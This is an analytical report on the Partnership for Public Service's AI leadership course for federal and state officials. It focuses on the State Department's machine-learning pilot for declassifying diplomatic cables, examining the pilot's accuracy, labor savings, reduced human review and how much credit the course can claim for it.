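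The latest impact report from the Partnership for Public Service counts people trained but has no data on what they learned in the AI program. It quotes an unnamed participant who had understood AI "very superficially" before the course. An earlier Partnership article attributes the same words to Eric Stein, a State Department official who finished the course in May 2022. The report also announces an "AI Leadership Maturity Model" for the coming year. This might give the Partnership a way to measure progress, but the Partnership has not explained how the model will work.

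### Projects and changed behavior

The Partnership for Public Service has written that participants "become change agents" who lead their agencies in adopting AI, but it offered no evidence for this. It also claimed, more specifically, that the program had "enabled hundreds of AI-focused projects" by May 2025. It described the types of project but published no list.

The number is believable, partly because it could count plans alone. Every participant draws up a use case project, so the 600 or more people trained by then would have produced hundreds of plans even if agencies carried out none of them. The Partnership has also written that graduates "created and implemented" projects, but did not say how many were implemented.

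Participants may also share a project. In September 2023, Catrina Pavlik-Keenan was about to start the course as her colleague James Holzer finished it. She planned to take over his project and see how much further she could get, according to the transcript in the Office of Government Information Services' *FOIA Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023). This is a sensible way to continue a project after the course ends, but it makes a simple count of projects harder to interpret.

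The Partnership has published accounts from three other graduates, whose projects reached different stages. Sarah Pollock, who ran technology procurement at NASA, wrote a full project plan after she and a colleague discussed using bots in her office. The colleague later became director of the division behind a new NASA procurement platform. When the Partnership interviewed Pollock, they had only "considered doing a pilot program".

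Chazara Clark-Smith's account is the strongest of the three and describes concrete changes at work. She told the Partnership for Public Service that, as a result of the program, she wrote published policies for governing AI across the IRS, set up an AI advisory council and a discussion network in its technology organization, and found existing systems that the agency could use to monitor its AI. But AI governance was her job, so she might have done much of this without the course. Her account also does not cover whether the IRS now makes better decisions about AI.

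In Maryland, Stephanie Garland was "on the verge" of delivering a glossary of data terms for state employees, who often used different words for the same thing. She told the Partnership for Public Service that other participants had given her "very solid advice" drawn from similar work in their states. Agencies that share data need to agree on what it means, although a glossary is not itself an AI system. Her claim that the course improved a project she was already working on is modest and easy to believe.

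### Declassifying cables at the State Department

Stein's project is the only one with published measurements of its results. In the Partnership for Public Service's *Leadership program inspires an AI revolution at the State Department*, he said the idea came from a session on using AI to manage and share data, where he began to wonder why his office spent so much time declassifying records by hand. According to the article, the resulting software cost $400,000 to develop and was 97 percent as accurate as manual review. Stein said it cut staff time by about 60 percent and saved roughly half a year's work.

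The records were cables, the official messages between Washington and American embassies. Under an executive order, classified records of lasting historical value become declassified after 25 years unless a review finds a reason to keep them secret. State's reviewers had been opening about 100,000 cables a year one at a time, and Stein said they released 98 to 99 percent of them. Jeffery Charlston, who heads the division responsible for these reviews, warned in an article for the American Historical Association (2023) that the yearly number would pass 650,000 by 2030. Classified email would add millions more records.

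The department's data scientists trained a model on reviewers' decisions from 2020 and 2021 about cables from 1995 and 1996. The model scores each new cable from 0 (similar to those the reviewers released) to 1 (similar to those they withheld). In a test on cables from 1997, the software proposed releasing anything that scored below 0.01 and withholding anything above 0.90, and left the rest for people to decide. Early versions were only 50 or 60 percent accurate, Stein recalled, and some of the odd results came from badly structured data.

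The test results come from the State Department's slides, *Piloting Machine Learning for Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Requests* (2023), and Charlston gave the same accuracy rates. Outside of tests, the department first used the software on the 1998 cables. *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024), a poster by department staff, reports how often reviewers agreed with the software.

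| | 1997 cables (test) | 1998 cables (first live use) |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 78,023 | 121,536 |
| Software proposed to declassify | 48,707 | 72,891 |
| Software proposed to withhold | 883 | 1,427 |
| Left undecided | 28,433 | 47,218 |
| Reviewers agreed with declassifying | 99.29% | 99.9% of a sample of 1,587 |
| Reviewers agreed with withholding | 81.43% | 86.9% of all 1,427 |

These numbers contradict one detail in the Partnership's article, which said Stein's pilots had "declassified more than 78,000 diplomatic cables". That figure is the number of cables in the test set. People also reviewed all of them, and the software proposed releasing fewer than 49,000.

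The 97 percent figure is also less impressive than it looks. Reviewers released so many of the 1997 cables that declassifying everything unread would have matched their decisions 96.53 percent of the time, according to State's own slides. The software did better on the cables it decided, matching reviewers on 98.97 percent. Releasing all of those cables would have matched them on 97.85 percent, so the software cut errors roughly in half, from 1,065 to 510. It was mainly useful for picking out the cables that people most needed to read.

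Releasing something that should stay secret is the more dangerous mistake. Reviewers had withheld about 2,700 of the cables from 1997, and the software would have released 346 of them (about 13 percent). Some of the 346 may have been harmless. David Kirby, who managed the department's electronic archive, said that when reviewers rechecked cases where they had disagreed with the software, they often sided with the software.

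The saving in staff time was at first an estimate. The software gave high-confidence results for 63.56 percent of the test cables, which people could in principle skip. Charlston later reported that the department had cut labor on cables by more than 60 percent, after counting the data scientists' time.

For the 1998 cables, reviewers first read a sample so that the data scientists could adjust the model to new topics and current sensitivities. The software then sorted the whole year's cables in 20 minutes. Reviewers checked every cable it marked for withholding and a sample of those it marked for release, and the data scientists retrained it on the results. In a second round of checks, reviewers agreed with only 58.1 percent of the proposed withholdings, against an expected 85 percent. Stehle and colleagues blamed reviewers' misreading of the declassification guidance, which would mean that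 the human decisions used to judge the software were unreliable for a time. They reported that reinforcing the policy had solved the problem.

People decided about 20 percent of the 1998 cables, and the department accepted the software's decision on the rest. The State Department's *AI Pilot Results*, slides from June 2024, reported that the software had reviewed 450,000 cables in total and likewise gave an 80 percent cut in the volume left for people.

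One of the course's main lessons is that AI should not make decisions, but the best-known project to come out of the course depends on relaxing that rule. Reviewers read only a sample of the cables that the software cleared with confidence, so the software in effect decided most of the releases. Charlston acknowledged that the department had been willing "to surrender some direct human oversight". That may be reasonable given the volume of records.

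Outsiders worried about errors in both directions. At the September 2023 meeting, Jason Baron, a professor at the University of Maryland, pointed out that software with 98 percent accuracy would make 20,000 mistakes in a million documents, and asked what would happen when a secret was released by mistake. Stein admitted he had no great answer, but replied that people make mistakes too, that the department had added checks, and that the alternative might be to release nothing.

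The National Security Archive's *Questions for the State Dept. After News it Launched a Pilot Program* (2023) raised the opposite danger, that a model trained on overcautious decisions would learn to be overcautious. The archive, a group of historians who request and publish government records, asked whether the State Department's model learned from agencies' initial decisions or from decisions that had survived an appeal. It noted that an inter-agency panel overrules agencies' declassification decisions 70 percent of the time.

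The 70 percent figure covers disputed cases, so it does not mean that most of State's decisions were wrong. But historians are likely to care most about disputed records, and a high overall accuracy rate would hide mistakes in such a small group. Stein said the team had started by assuming that its past reviews were perfect, which he called a risk. When Lauren Harper of the archive asked about a related pilot for Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests, he told her that it did not yet learn from contested decisions, but that doing so was "a great idea".

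All of these accuracy figures come from State's own staff. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar year 2024* (2025) repeated the total of 450,000 cables but did not assess how well the software handled them. The board, which advises the government on secrecy, also described a conference panel with one of its members, Carmen Medina. The panelists agreed that both the government and the public would have to accept some errors.

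Public release has been slower than review. Federal News Network reported in October 2023 that the State Department had published the first few dozen cables, all from late 1997. In its *Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2025), published in March, the department still described releases of 1997 cables and promised more each month. That appears to be its latest public account of the system.

Signs of wider use appeared before then. The Office of the Historian's *Advisory Committee on Historical Diplomatic Documentation December 9-10, 2024 Minutes* (2024) records officials' hope that AI would speed up declassification for the department's published history of American foreign policy, with results starting in 2025. But State canceled the committee's September and December 2025 meetings, according to PRIA's *State Department Ditches History Committee Meetings for 2025* (2025). Outside historians had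 used the committee's meetings to question officials about declassification.

### How much credit the course deserves

State's own documents support the central part of the story Stein told the Partnership, that the pilot grew out of the course. Its September 2023 slides name the course and reproduce his project charter, which is dated May 13, 2022, five months before the pilot began. The charter describes the problem, lists the offices involved and schedules a month-long trial. Stein also said yes when Pavlik-Keenan asked him at the meeting whether the pilot had started as his class project.

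Most other accounts leave out the course. Charlston described a joint effort by his reviewers, the department's data scientists and its technology bureau to cope with a "digital tsunami" of records. The June 2024 slides also present the project as a response to growing volume and do not mention the course. In the Office of the Historian's *Advisory Committee on Historical Diplomatic Documentation September 12–13, 2022 Minutes* (2022), written just before the pilot, Charlston told outside historians about an "experiment using computer-assisted review", which he also presented as a response to the volume of digital records. FedScoop's *How the State Department used AI and machine learning* credits the course with Stein's idea, but Microsoft sponsors the program and its federal business underwrote the article.

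Charlston's silence about where the idea began is consistent with Stein's account. He was explaining to historians how the software worked and what it would mean for their research, and they had little reason to care where a senior official first thought of it. A project can start with one person's idea in a classroom and still need three offices to build it. Stein told the September 2023 meeting that none of it would have been possible without all three.

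It is much harder to know what State would have done if Stein had never enrolled. The Public Interest Declassification Board had already recommended machine learning for declassification in 2020, the year before he started the course. State had been building its electronic archive since 2016 and had a team of data scientists. It also had a pressing reason to act, since the existing process would fail by 2025, according to Stein's charter. Stein was reading about AI in the department's library before the course, so he might have reached the same idea on his own.

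On the other hand, other agencies faced the same growth in records and had the same recommendation from the board, yet Charlston called State's system the first use of machine learning in any US declassification program. State did have an unusual advantage in its large, uniform collection of cables that people had already reviewed, but its reviewers were still working through cables by hand when Stein started the course. The most likely explanation is that the course made the project happen sooner, by giving a senior official with the right resources a reason to write a plan and a deadline for finishing it. Nobody has published evidence of how much time that saved.

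Stein's experience may also differ from that of current participants, because he seems to have taken a longer course. He described four hours of training a month from October to May, which could have come to 32 hours, compared with 18 now.
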